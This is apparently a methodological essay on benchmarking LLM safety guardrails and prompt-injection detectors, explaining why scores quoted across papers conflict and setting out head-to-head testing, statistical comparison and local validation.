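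The same page gives the revision of every dataset as "unspecified", which weakens the company's own rule, because two entries marked "unspecified" may look identical even though their data differ. ToxicChat, for example, has revisions named 1123 and 0124. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of new labels by having three annotators relabel a sample of GuardReasoner's apparent errors with the model's explanations in view. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the F1 of Llama Guard 3 then fell from 79.7% to 77.7%, while that of GuardReasoner 8B rose from 72.0% to 83.4%, which reversed their order. The procedure favoured GuardReasoner, because the annotators looked only at that model's errors. But even an unbiased revision would affect some guardrails more than others, so adding a constant to an old score cannot convert it to a new revision.

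NVIDIA's Aegis Guard shows the effect of label mapping. Its Defensive version counts the category "Needs Caution" as harmful, while its Permissive version counts it as benign. According to *WildGuard*, the 2024 paper that introduced the guardrail of that name, the Defensive version has the higher F1 on WildGuard's test set (78.5% against 71.5%), but the Permissive version has the higher F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset (74.7% against 67.5%). A figure for "Aegis Guard" that omits the mapping could therefore be about seven points too high or too low for the version a reader has in mind.

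Scores on different metrics can look alike by coincidence. For the first Llama Guard on ToxicChat, Meta's paper *Llama Guard* reports an AUPRC of 0.626, and *WildGuard* reports an F1 of 61.6%. Because the metrics differ, one score does not confirm the other. Meta also wrote the dataset's own categories into the guardrail's prompt. In other cases, different metrics give very different scores for the same run. In a single run on assistant replies, HiveTraceGuard-Pro had an F1 of 0.671 for the harmful class and a macro-F1 of 0.821.

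That macro-F1 was measured at the default threshold, which is equivalent to 0.5. Oblakov and colleagues also searched for the best threshold on the same replies, which raised the macro-F1 by 0.061, to about 0.88. For this reason, *Benchmarks & Model Cards* keeps the highest F1 at any threshold separate from F1 at 0.5. A developer who copies the higher figure but deploys the guardrail with its default settings will get the lower one.

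### One guardrail in two harnesses

Even if all other conditions match, the harness can change the result. Oblakov and colleagues used one harness to compare HiveTraceGuard-Pro with other guardrails and another for internal tests. Both harnesses ran the same model weights on the same 945 Russian replies, of which 61 were harmful. The counts below follow from the error rates they report.

| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
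|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 51 of 61 | 50 of 61 |
| Benign replies flagged | 23 of 884 | 38 of 884 |
| Recall | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| FPR | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 68.9% | 56.8% |
| F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

The internal harness produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss. These errors lowered precision by 12 points because only 6.5% of the replies are harmful. Each additional percentage point of FPR adds about nine false alarms, compared with a total of only about 50 true ones. If half of the replies had been harmful, the same recall and FPR would have given a precision of 97% in one harness and 95% in the other.

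A second test set from the same team confirms this. It contains 6,355 requests, 43% of them harmful, many disguised by changes such as swapped keyboard layouts. On this set, the internal harness produced 25 more false alarms and 15 fewer misses, but precision fell only from 83.5% to 82.9% and F1 from 0.853 to 0.852.

Oblakov and colleagues explain that the two harnesses serve the model through different software paths, which can give different labels to identical items. Neither result is wrong, but a buyer who copied the precision of 68.9% would expect 31% of alarms on such replies to be false and might find that 43% are. The harnesses also don't always score the same items. On the Aegis-2.0 benchmark replies, the internal harness scored 813 items and the comparison harness 852, and all 39 extra items were benign.

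A harness also needs a rule for answers that contain no usable verdict. Oblakov and colleagues leave such items out of a guardrail's score. Liu and colleagues used general-purpose models as guardrails, and when a model refused to judge a prompt because of its content, they counted the refusal as a verdict of "harmful". A refusal to judge a harmless prompt is therefore a false positive under Liu's rule but is left out of the score under Oblakov's. The choice makes a large difference here because average refusal rates ranged from 25% for GPT-4 to 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

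The same problem arose earlier in general AI evaluation. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The difference of about 15 points came from the harnesses, the software used to run and score the test.

### ToxicChat scores in four papers

Published figures can diverge widely, as they do for Llama Guard 3 8B on ToxicChat. The table gives its F1 in percent and adds three other guardrails that help to explain the differences. A dash means that the paper gives no score. The last column comes from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026).

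| Guardrail | *WildGuard* | Liu and colleagues | Oblakov and colleagues | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | – | 53.12 | 29.9 | – |
| WildGuard | 70.8 | 70.80 | 43.5 | – |
| GuardReasoner 8B | – | 78.79 | – | 74.80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.4 | 25.40 | – | 61.41 |

Llama Guard 3's score drops by almost half between the two papers that report one. A reader might suspect that Oblakov and colleagues ran it badly, since they were comparing it with their own product. Their scores on other datasets make that unlikely:

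| Dataset | Llama Guard 3 8B, Liu | Llama Guard 3 8B, Oblakov | WildGuard, Liu | WildGuard, Oblakov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench replies | 85.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| BeaverTails replies | 67.8 | 67.8 | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 79.7 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| ToxicChat | 53.1 | 29.9 | 70.8 | 43.5 |

On three datasets, the two papers agree to within a point for both guardrails. A wrong model version or prompt format would probably have lowered those scores too, so the cause most likely lies in the ToxicChat data. The two teams used different amounts of it (2,853 and 5,083 prompts).

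If the 2,230 extra prompts were mostly benign, the smaller share of harmful prompts would reduce F1, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. In an earlier test in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Llama Guard 3 caught about half of the harmful prompts. At that rate, its F1 would fall to 29.9% only if it flagged the extra benign prompts four to five times as often as the other benign ones. The teams may also have used different labels, or the extra prompts may include harmful ones that both guardrails tend to miss.

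Islam and colleagues give no ToxicChat score for Llama Guard 3 8B or WildGuard, although they give WildGuardMix scores for both. Whatever their reason, leaving a score blank is better than quoting one measured on different data. Their ToxicChat score for GuardReasoner 8B is four points below the one its developers report, while the two teams' WildGuardMix scores almost match (89.0% and 89.2%). Here too, the ToxicChat data are a more likely cause of the gap than a mistake in running the guardrail.

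The scores for OpenAI's moderation service differ most, at 25.4% and 61.4%. Yet Islam and colleagues give the service an F1 of 12.1% on WildGuardMix, exactly the figure in *WildGuard*. They may have copied that score and measured the other one in the same row of their table. OpenAI hosts the service and can replace the model behind it at any time, so the two scores might even describe different models.

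### Copies that look like confirmations

Liu and colleagues state that they used the other guardrails' original code to replicate their results. For six of the systems, however, all 36 scores on harmful prompts equal those in *WildGuard*, which gives one decimal place, and all 36 have a zero as the second decimal. If the team had measured these scores itself, only about one in ten would end in zero. Llama Guard 3's scores, such as 53.12% and 79.69%, end in various digits. The team most likely measured some rows of the table and copied others.

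The copied scores may well be accurate, but a reader who takes them for a replication will trust them too much. The WildGuard score of 70.8% on ToxicChat appears in two papers but probably comes from only one test. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025), which presents a related guardrail for images and text, gives five scores for Llama Guard 3 8B on model replies that match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal. Someone looking for independent evidence about Llama Guard 3 could easily mistake these for two tests that agree perfectly.

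Perfect agreement between two papers' results is suspicious when the original test involved unstated choices. Oblakov and colleagues got slightly different results when they ran their own model in their two harnesses, so two independent teams would rarely match to a hundredth of a percentage point on five datasets.

### How often do different reporters disagree?

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited a collection of about 102,000 published evaluation results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The audit concerns AI benchmarks in general, such as tests of mathematics and coding, and does not address guardrails specifically.

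In this collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party, so anyone who quotes one of these figures usually has no second result to check it against. Counting each metric separately, 96.5% of the results also lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. Where a model's developer and an outside party had both reported on the same benchmark, the outside parties stated 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers stated none.

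Reuel and colleagues also looked at how often reporters disagree. In 94 of the 181 groups of results that had the same metric and came from several organisations (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5%. That percentage applies only to the small set of groups in which organisations could be compared on one metric, so it doesn't mean that half of all published figures are unreliable. Of the roughly 900 model-benchmark combinations with more than one reporter, 7.2% showed a difference above the threshold.

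The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark and ignores random variation. On a benchmark with 50 questions, three changed answers would exceed it. The audit is therefore better evidence that second reports are rare than that they usually conflict. The ToxicChat scores are more direct evidence of conflict for guardrails, but they are only one case.

### The case for quoting

Quoting published figures saves the time and money needed to test every candidate. Batzner and colleagues describe the cost of rerunning whole leaderboards as extreme. To save money, Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1-preview on only 5% of each dataset, or at least 100 items. Most guardrails are much cheaper to run than that model. At the median response times that Oblakov and colleagues report, sending their 77,643 test items one at a time to all 35 guardrails in their comparison would take about 55 hours. Setting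 up 35 guardrails correctly probably takes longer than running them. A buyer with three candidates and a few thousand prompts has much less work to do, and can use published figures to choose the three.

Some systems can't be rerun, for example because the company has withdrawn the model or kept the test data private, as HiveTrace did with its Russian test sets. A quoted figure may then be the only one available, and it is reasonable to cite it as someone else's result, but nobody else can find out which conditions produced it. If a closed service is still available, a buyer can at least test it with their own prompts. This is worth doing because figures for closed models can vary widely. On 239 harmful HarmBench prompts, *WildGuard* reports an F1 of 100% for GPT-4, which means GPT-4 caught all of them, while *GuardReasoner* reports 78.7%, which corresponds to only 155. The two teams may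 have used different GPT-4 versions or different instructions.

There is good reason to follow the developer's instructions in a rerun, since developers can also argue that they know the best settings for their own guardrails and that an outsider's rerun may underestimate them. But a published figure doesn't always come from the recommended settings. Oblakov and colleagues advise users to give HiveTraceGuard-Pro a reply as an assistant's turn in a conversation, but for the scores in their paper, they presented each reply as if a user had written it. On Aegis-2.0 replies, the recommended format lowered macro-F1 from 0.807 to 0.799. The difference is small, but they compared the two formats on only one English benchmark, so the effect on the others is unknown.

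The most serious argument for quoting is that testers may build poor adapters for rival products. An adapter is the part of a harness that formats prompts for one guardrail and reads its answers. Google's ShieldGemma may be an example. The F1 scores in *GuardReasoner* imply that the 9B model caught 85 of the 100 harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and the 2B model caught only 3. In Oblakov and colleagues' comparison, the 2B model scored slightly higher overall than the 9B model. That overall score also covers other datasets, but the fact that the 2B model did so poorly in only one of the two papers suggests a problem with the adapter or threshold.

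Rerunning rivals this way makes a developer's own product look better. Quoting the rivals' published scores would be more generous to them, but the comparison still wouldn't be valid, because those scores and the developer's own would come from different conditions. A better remedy is to check each adapter against a published figure before using it.

### Legitimate uses of a quoted figure

To check an adapter, a tester runs the guardrail on a public dataset under the published conditions and compares the result with the published one. Oblakov and colleagues provide code that should give a macro-F1 of 0.813 on the Aegis-2.0 test set. A tester who gets 0.813 has very probably loaded the right model and built the prompt correctly. The overlap between Aegis-2.0 and the guardrail's training data doesn't matter, because the tester is only checking the adapter.

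The best dataset for such a check has many items of both classes. On the 945 Russian replies, 15 extra false alarms and one extra miss changed F1 by 0.085, so a mismatch there could look more serious than it is. It is safer to compare counts of misses and false alarms, where the source gives them, than F1 scores. If the results still differ, the tester can go through the conditions one by one. The ToxicChat case suggests starting with the number of rows and the labels.

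Quoted figures are also useful for planning. A published FPR, for example, helps a tester decide how many benign prompts to collect. Published results can help a buyer drop weak candidates early, especially when a vendor reports a weakness in its own product. Oblakov and colleagues found that HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 40 of 71 safe replies in their reserved test set. Vendors have little reason to exaggerate such a result, so a buyer who needs to screen Russian role-play conversations, like those in the test, could take it as a strong warning.

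A quoted figure can give context in a report, as long as the reader can see whose result it is. Liu and colleagues compare GuardReasoner with another guardrail, R2-Guard, using AUPRC scores that they openly take from the R2-Guard paper. On BeaverTails, GuardReasoner 8B scored 91.1% and R2-Guard scored 83.0%. They conclude that GuardReasoner performs better, but the figures alone don't support this, because the comparison assumes that both teams used the same rows, labels and settings. The eight-point gap is smaller than the differences that changes in data or harness produced for LLaMA 65B, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. To support the claim, they would have to run both guardrails on the same items.

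## What does a head-to-head comparison require?

In a head-to-head comparison, one tester runs all the guardrails on the same items under the same rules. This removes many of the differences in data, labels and software that make quoted scores hard to compare. It also shows which items each guardrail got right, which the tester needs to know to judge whether a small gap could be chance. The comparison can still be unfair if the tester runs a rival in the wrong format, picks a threshold that suits one product, or drops items after seeing the results.

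### Deciding the rules before the first run

Testers should start by writing down the question, the data, the main metrics and their criteria for excluding items or datasets. A good question names the kind of text and the error rate the application can tolerate, such as "Which of these three guardrails catches the most injections in tool outputs at an FPR of 1%?" If the question is only which guardrail is best, testers can pick a flattering dataset or average after seeing the results.

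Exclusions can matter as much as the choice of data. Hu compared dedicated guardrails with general-purpose models on six datasets and left out a seventh, which tests whether a model can recognize immoral actions. The exclusion is reasonable because content-safety guardrails aren't meant to judge morality, but including the dataset would have changed the averages. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the general-purpose models, flagged every acceptable action in it, and OLMo-2-7B missed 79% of the immoral ones. Readers can trust such an exclusion more if the tester announced it before running any tests.

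The plan should also fix the version of every guardrail. For IBM, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences against jailbreaks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, their paper, names the exact OpenAI moderation model and the dated version of Microsoft's Azure interface that they called. For hosted services like these, the tester should also record the dates of the run.

### Adapters and unreadable answers

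Each guardrail needs an adapter that follows its documentation. Artificial Analysis used the built-in templates of some guardrails and the developers' published templates for others. gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma take a user-supplied policy, so the company wrote one for each. It published these policies and templates, so others can check or repeat the setup.

Small details of the prompt can decide a general-purpose model's result. When Hu asked such models to answer "A" to flag an item and "B" to let it through, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. When Hu swapped the letters, it flagged 33%. A general-purpose model's score therefore applies only to the exact prompt that produced it.

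Before the main run, the tester should reproduce a published score with each adapter. The IBM comparison seems to contain an error that this check would catch. It lists the recall of OpenAI's moderation service as 17.1% and 7.4% on two sets of prompts, but 84.5% on the two sets combined. Combined recall must fall between the two separate values. Swapping "safe" and "unsafe" in the separate results reproduces the combined figures, so the true combined recall is about 15%. The reversed figures would mean that the service flagged nearly every harmless prompt, but it actually flagged about 1 in 800.

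Testers also need a rule for answers that contain no readable verdict. Fomin tried a prompt that told a Llama model to reason before judging, but on the attacks the model always ran out of space before it reached a verdict, and he excluded that prompt from the comparison.

Oblakov and colleagues exclude individual unreadable answers. This usually removes few items, but in one case it removed 421 of a dataset's 1,709. Suppose all 1,709 items were harmful and the guardrail caught 90% of those with a readable verdict. Its recall would be 90% if unreadable answers were excluded, 68% if they counted as misses, and 92% if they counted as flags. Excluding them also means that two guardrails are no longer scored on the same items.

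When a guardrail gives no usable answer, the best rule is to score the prompt by what the application would do with it. The prompt counts as flagged if the application would block it, and as let through otherwise. The report should give the number of unusable answers for each guardrail.

### Default settings and matched false-positive rates

A comparison should report each guardrail's recall and FPR at its default settings, as well as its recall at a matched FPR. The matched figure shows which guardrail catches more when both wrongly flag harmless inputs at the same rate. The tester should set the thresholds for the matched result on separate labelled data, using the same data and method for every guardrail, because a developer who tunes only their own product gives it an advantage.

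Two results from the IBM comparison show why the matched figure is needed. They come from tests on 376 attacks and 10,327 benign prompts, and the false-positive rates are calculated from those counts and the published recall and precision.

| Guardrail | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier trained by the IBM team | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

Granite Guardian catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so neither guardrail is better on both measures. In this test Granite Guardian returned only yes or no, but the DeBERTa classifier returns a score. The tester could therefore lower the classifier's threshold until its FPR on separate benign prompts matches Granite Guardian's 5.2%, then compare recall on the test prompts. The report should include both guardrails' FPRs on the test prompts, since they will rarely match exactly.

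If neither guardrail has an adjustable threshold, the choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, Granite Guardian would be the better of these two only if a miss were more than about 660 times as bad as a false alarm.

Fomin matched false-positive rates in a test of prompt injections hidden in emails, tool outputs and other content. He compared his probe, which returns a score, with a Llama model that judged the same prompts under four different instructions.

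| Detector | Recall on hidden injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama judge, plain instruction | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama judge, instruction that names hidden injections | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama judge, three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Fomin's probe | 68.2% | 3.4% |

At an FPR of about 3.5%, the probe's recall is 22 percentage points higher than the judge's. A developer of the judge could have reported the opposite result by quoting 93.0% for the judge and 68.2% for the probe. To compare the probe fairly with the "security analyst" version of the judge, Fomin would have to lower the probe's threshold until its FPR also reached 18.9%.

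Matching false-positive rates can also shrink a lead without reversing it. At its default threshold, the probe's recall on hidden injections in the full benchmark was 39 percentage points higher than Llama Guard's, but its FPR was also higher, at 6.8% against 3.0%. A stricter threshold lowered the probe's FPR to 3.7% and its lead to 26 points.

Even when guardrails have the same overall FPR, their FPRs can vary widely between kinds of benign text. The "security analyst" judge flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, although its overall FPR was 18.9%. The tester should therefore match FPRs on benign text similar to what the application handles, or at least report the FPR for each benign dataset.

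### Marking overlap and releasing the verdicts

A comparison should mark every score that may have been raised by known overlap between the test data and the training data. Developers can search their own training data but rarely their rivals', so an honest developer may mark more of its own scores than its rivals', and an unmarked score may still be affected by overlap. Oblakov and colleagues mark five of their own scores and both Aegis-2.0 scores of an NVIDIA guardrail trained partly on data from that benchmark.

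Finally, the tester should release each guardrail's verdict on every item, along with the item's identifier, its label and, where available, the guardrail's score. The tester can do this even when licences prevent republishing the text. Hu releases identifiers, labels, verdicts and confidence scores, and readers get the text from the original datasets.

Item-level verdicts help readers find and correct mistakes. In the IBM comparison, Azure's service has the same accuracy (98.3%), recall (58.5%) and precision (88.0%) on both sets of prompts. These figures can't be right for the set with 1,844 attacks among 11,387 prompts, because if the service missed 41.5% of the attacks, its accuracy could be at most 93.3%. The combined results imply that recall on that set was about 20%. With the verdicts, a reader could calculate the correct figures instead of inferring them.

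### McNemar's test

The verdicts also show whether a difference between two guardrails could easily be chance. Suppose guardrail A catches 880 of 1,000 harmful prompts and guardrail B catches 860. The same totals can arise in very different ways:

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 810 | 858 |
| Caught only by A | 70 | 22 |
| Caught only by B | 50 | 2 |
| Missed by both | 70 | 118 |
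| McNemar's statistic | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.00004 |
| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | −0.1 to 4.1 | 1.0 to 3.0 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the guardrails disagree. If both were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin. With b prompts caught only by A and c caught only by B, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

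The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the guardrails were equally good. A split of 70 to 50 could plausibly be luck, but 22 to 2 almost certainly isn't. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, the tester should calculate the p-value directly from the coin-toss probabilities. This also gives 0.00004 for the second column.

Published totals don't show which of these cases applies. Totals of 880 and 860 are consistent with anything from 20 disagreements, all in A's favour, to 260, split 140 to 120. McNemar's statistic would be 20 with the fewest disagreements and 1.5 (p = 0.21) with the most. Comparing the guardrails' separate confidence intervals doesn't help either. The intervals, 85.8% to 89.9% for A and 83.7% to 88.0% for B, overlap in both columns, even though A is clearly better in the second.

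How often the guardrails disagree also determines how large the test set must be. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points at p < 0.05, a tester needs about 2,350 harmful prompts if the guardrails disagree on 12% of them, but about 470 if they disagree on 2.4%.

The same test works for false alarms on benign prompts. It assumes independent items, so ten paraphrases of one attack shouldn't count as ten disagreements.

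### The paired bootstrap and many comparisons

McNemar's test doesn't work for precision or F1, because precision is a share of the flagged items and each guardrail flags a different set. A paired bootstrap can compare these measures instead. It resamples the test set, keeping both guardrails' verdicts for each item drawn, and calculates the difference between their scores for each resample to give an interval for the difference.

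Suppose the test with many disagreements also included 9,000 benign prompts. A flagged 180 of them and B flagged 135, with 100 flagged by both. The results would be approximately:

| | A | B | A minus B, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.0 | −0.1 to 4.1 |
| FPR | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Precision | 83.0% | 86.4% | −3.4 | −5.2 to −1.7 |
| F1 | 85.4% | 86.2% | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.7 |

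Guardrail A clearly raises more false alarms and may catch more harmful prompts. F1 alone would show no clear difference, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the two guardrails behave alike.

Testing many guardrails makes it more likely that chance will produce a "significant" difference. Fifteen guardrails form 105 pairs. If all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average.

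Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, here 0.0005, then the next with 0.05 divided by 104, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The split of 22 to 2 would pass easily. A developer who only wants to compare one product with fourteen rivals can say so in advance and correct for fourteen comparisons instead of 105, which raises the first limit to 0.0036. Each additional metric or dataset adds comparisons unless the plan names one as the main result.

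### Four published comparisons

None of the four comparisons below meets the whole protocol, although each ran its systems on a common set of items.

| | Oblakov and colleagues | Artificial Analysis | Hu | Zizzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a matched FPR | No | No | No | No |
| Known training overlap marked | Yes | No | Yes | Only for classifiers the team trained |
| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Left out of the score | Not stated | No results excluded (2 unreadable of 8,388) | Not stated |
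| Released for checking | Model only | Prompts | Item-level verdicts and code | Code |
| Test of differences between guardrails | No | No | No | No |

Oblakov and colleagues ran all fifteen guardrails in their main table themselves, which is a strength. But three of the nineteen groups of tests behind the overall ranking are their own, and they used them while developing their guardrail, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Of the 35 guardrails they tested, it ranks third on all nineteen groups and fifth on the sixteen public ones. It leads the fourth-placed guardrail by 0.0012 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of the team's test sets, its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.011 across three training runs, so the order of third and fourth place could easily change.

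The published rates still allow a rough check of one claim. On ordinary Russian requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro has an F1 of 0.88 and SingGuard-2B has 0.87. The rates imply that HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed about 17 of 345 harmful requests and SingGuard-2B about 41, and that they wrongly flagged about 69 and 50 of 4,234 benign ones, respectively. McNemar's statistic for the misses would be above 7, with p below 0.01, even if the two guardrails never missed the same request, which is the least favourable case for the test. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's higher recall is therefore probably not due to chance, but the totals aren't enough to tell whether its extra false alarms are. The result also comes from one of the team's own datasets, so it is weak evidence about Russian requests from other sources.

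The comparison of replies is weaker because Oblakov and colleagues gave every guardrail each reply without the request that prompted it. This treats all guardrails alike, but it may disadvantage those that use the request to interpret the reply.

Artificial Analysis followed the developers' instructions more closely, but this meant that the guardrails applied different policies. NVIDIA's template for one of its guardrails lists sexual content and profanity among the unsafe categories. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard allows a "steamy romance scene" between consenting adults. The two guardrails could therefore disagree about a prompt because their instructions differ, and one of them would be scored as wrong against the dataset's label. The ranking compares each guardrail together with its policy, which is useful to buyers who will use that policy but less useful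 to others.

The company also doesn't mark overlap between training and test data, although WildGuard's training data overlap with the WildGuard benchmark, one of the three datasets in the test. Hu reports results affected by such overlap separately. XSTest, another of the three, has only 200 unsafe prompts. A recall of 90% on them has a confidence interval from 85% to 93%, so small gaps in the charts may be due to chance.

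Hu concludes that dedicated guardrails raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, which is true on average but not for every pair of models. The four guardrails flagged 4% to 19% of benign items, while the six general-purpose models flagged 33% on average. That average falls to 23% without Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 82%. OLMo-2-7B, another general-purpose model, flagged 11%, a smaller share than two of the four guardrails did.

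Each of Hu's datasets has only about 100 harmful items. If two guardrails disagreed on 12 of them, one would have to be right on at least 10 of the 12 for a p-value below 0.05, a recall difference of about 8 percentage points. Hu found that the ranking of five models stayed the same on smaller samples, but their F1 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.82, and models with closer scores would be harder to rank. Because Hu released the verdicts, anyone can run the missing paired tests and many of the matched-FPR comparisons.

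A broader set of benign prompts can reveal false positives that an earlier evaluation missed. SmoothLLM is a defence that alters several copies of a prompt, so that attacks which depend on exact characters stop working and the main model refuses. Zizzo and colleagues at IBM found that it produced many false positives on XSTest and on BoolQ, a set of harmless yes-or-no questions from Google searches. They report that SmoothLLM's original evaluation hadn't shown this poor performance on benign data. The published figures imply FPRs of about 15% and 19% across their two sets of prompts.

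Part of this increase may come from the main model or from how the test identifies refusals. Even without SmoothLLM, the language model Vicuna refused about 5% and 9% of the benign prompts. The memory figures suggest that SmoothLLM ran on a smaller model than this baseline, so SmoothLLM may not account for the whole increase. The team also identifies refusals by phrases from the SmoothLLM paper, including "I do not" and "Hello!", which could appear in a normal answer. Even so, the result is a good reason to test defences on several kinds of benign text, because the original evaluation did not reveal the problem.

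### Direct and indirect comparisons in medicine

Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare diagnostic tests. In a direct comparison, they give both tests to the same patients or randomly assign each patient to one test. In an indirect comparison, they take each test's accuracy from a different study, so differences between the patients may look like differences between the tests.

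Takwoingi, Leeflang and Deeks (2013) examined how often direct and indirect comparisons disagree in *Empirical Evidence of the Importance of Comparative Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. They found 248 reviews that compared tests, but only 31% of the 6,915 studies in those reviews had compared tests directly. Fifty-two meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, had enough studies of both kinds. In 10 of the 52, the tests ranked in opposite orders on direct and indirect evidence. In 25, the two estimates of one test's advantage differed by more than a factor of two, measured by an odds ratio that combines recall and FPR.

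The direct estimate wasn't necessarily right in every case where the two disagreed. But the indirect estimate has an additional source of error, and Takwoingi and colleagues recommend direct comparisons for choosing between tests.

*QUADAS-C* (Yang, Mallett and colleagues, 2021) is a checklist for judging studies that compare diagnostic tests. It covers how researchers selected patients, carried out the tests, established the correct diagnosis and handled missing results. Its questions include whether every patient received all the tests or was randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the others.

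For guardrails, the items correspond to patients and the labels to the correct diagnoses. So relabelling like that in *GuardReasoner*, where annotators saw that model's explanations, would count against a comparison.

Guardrail testers have less excuse than doctors for relying on indirect comparisons. A second diagnostic test can be painful, risky or expensive for the patient, but running a second guardrail on the same prompt usually takes less than a second.

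### When a rival cannot be run

Sometimes a direct comparison is impossible because a company has withdrawn a guardrail, its licence forbids testing, or it can't process the kind of input being tested. Fomin's benchmark includes conversations in which an AI agent receives formal descriptions of its tools. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have no place for these descriptions in their input, so he left their results blank. A recall of zero would have wrongly suggested that they had processed the attacks and missed them. His probe caught 99.2% of the attacks in these conversations at the default threshold, but this doesn't show that it would beat either guardrail on a version of the task they could process.

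For two other detectors, Fomin turned conversations into plain text with labels for each speaker. This makes a test possible, but if the developers don't document that format, the result is for an input format the tester improvised. ProtectAI v2's recall of 8% on hidden injections may be partly due to the format, although the detector also did poorly on AgentDojo's injections in Liu's test.

A tester doesn't need to run a rival guardrail if its item-level verdicts are available. For example, a developer could run a new guardrail on Hu's items and use McNemar's test to compare it with each of the ten systems in the main comparison, even if some of them were no longer available. The developer would need the same texts and labels, and would have to say that the other systems' verdicts came from Hu.

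When a rival has published only a total score, a guardrail that both parties tested can serve as a common reference. Suppose the rival's paper reports a 10-point lead over Llama Guard 3, and a developer measures a 15-point lead for their own product on the same dataset. Comparing the leads removes some, but not all, of the effect of different data. On ToxicChat, WildGuard's F1 lead over Llama Guard 3 was 17.7 points in *GuardReasoner* and 13.6 in Oblakov and colleagues' test, while each guardrail's score differed by more than 20 points between the two papers. The *GuardReasoner* lead probably also relies on a copied score.

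The 5-point gap between the two leads could therefore easily come from the data. The developer can report both leads, say who measured each, and treat the gap as a reason to seek a direct test, which it would need before claiming to outperform the rival.

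## How is a guardrail validated on local traffic, and when must that be repeated?

After a head-to-head comparison shows which guardrail does best on a shared set of prompts, the team that deploys it still needs to know its recall and FPR on their own users' prompts. They can estimate both by labelling a sample of their traffic and checking the guardrail's decisions against the labels. The estimates hold only while the guardrail, the main model, the traffic and the policy stay roughly the same.

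### Local validation and medicine's "external validation"

In medicine, "external validation" means testing an existing prediction model on data its developers didn't use. Local validation is therefore a form of external validation, but quoting an external reference figure isn't, because it involves no new test.

Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, recommend validating a model on new, representative data from the population it is meant for. They argue that results on data from a different population, which other researchers consider a stricter test, are hard to interpret, because a poor score may come from differences in the data and a good one may be luck.

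Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. This happened in 43.8% of the German cases but only 8.2% of cases in a group of Asian countries, where researchers had to change the score's constant term. In Europe, the score's probabilities fitted well in a study with a rate of 28%, but less well for some patients in studies with rates of 44% and 50%, even though those rates were closer to the German one. Similar base rates therefore didn't guarantee similar performance, which is one reason a bank can't rely on another bank's validation results.

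### Policy, sample, labels and settings

The team should first write down what the guardrail is supposed to flag, with examples of content it should flag and content it should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) shows a useful format, although its purpose there was to generate training data for Anthropic's guardrails. The paper's rules for chemical weapons allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, but prohibit help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

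Next, the team draws a random sample of traffic from a period long enough to cover normal variation in use. The sample should include prompts that the guardrail blocked. Blocked users often rephrase and try again, which adds variants of the same prompt to the log. A shadow deployment avoids this because the guardrail scores live traffic but its verdicts have no effect.

Annotators then label the prompts in random order, without seeing the guardrail's verdicts or scores. If they knew the guardrail had flagged a borderline prompt, they might be more likely to label it harmful, which would inflate the guardrail's measured precision.

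Finally, the team scores the sample with the deployed version, threshold and software, because a single setting can greatly change the results. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used reasoning models as safety judges and limited their output to 16 tokens. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each failed to return a valid score for any of 100 inputs, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score would hide this failure.

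The token limit needed also depended on the input. With o3, a limit of about 46 tokens was enough for half of a set of simple benign prompts to receive a valid score, but the same share of a set of harmful prompts with added attack text needed about 117. If a team validated a judge with a high limit and deployed it with a low one, the validation figures would not apply to the deployed guardrail.

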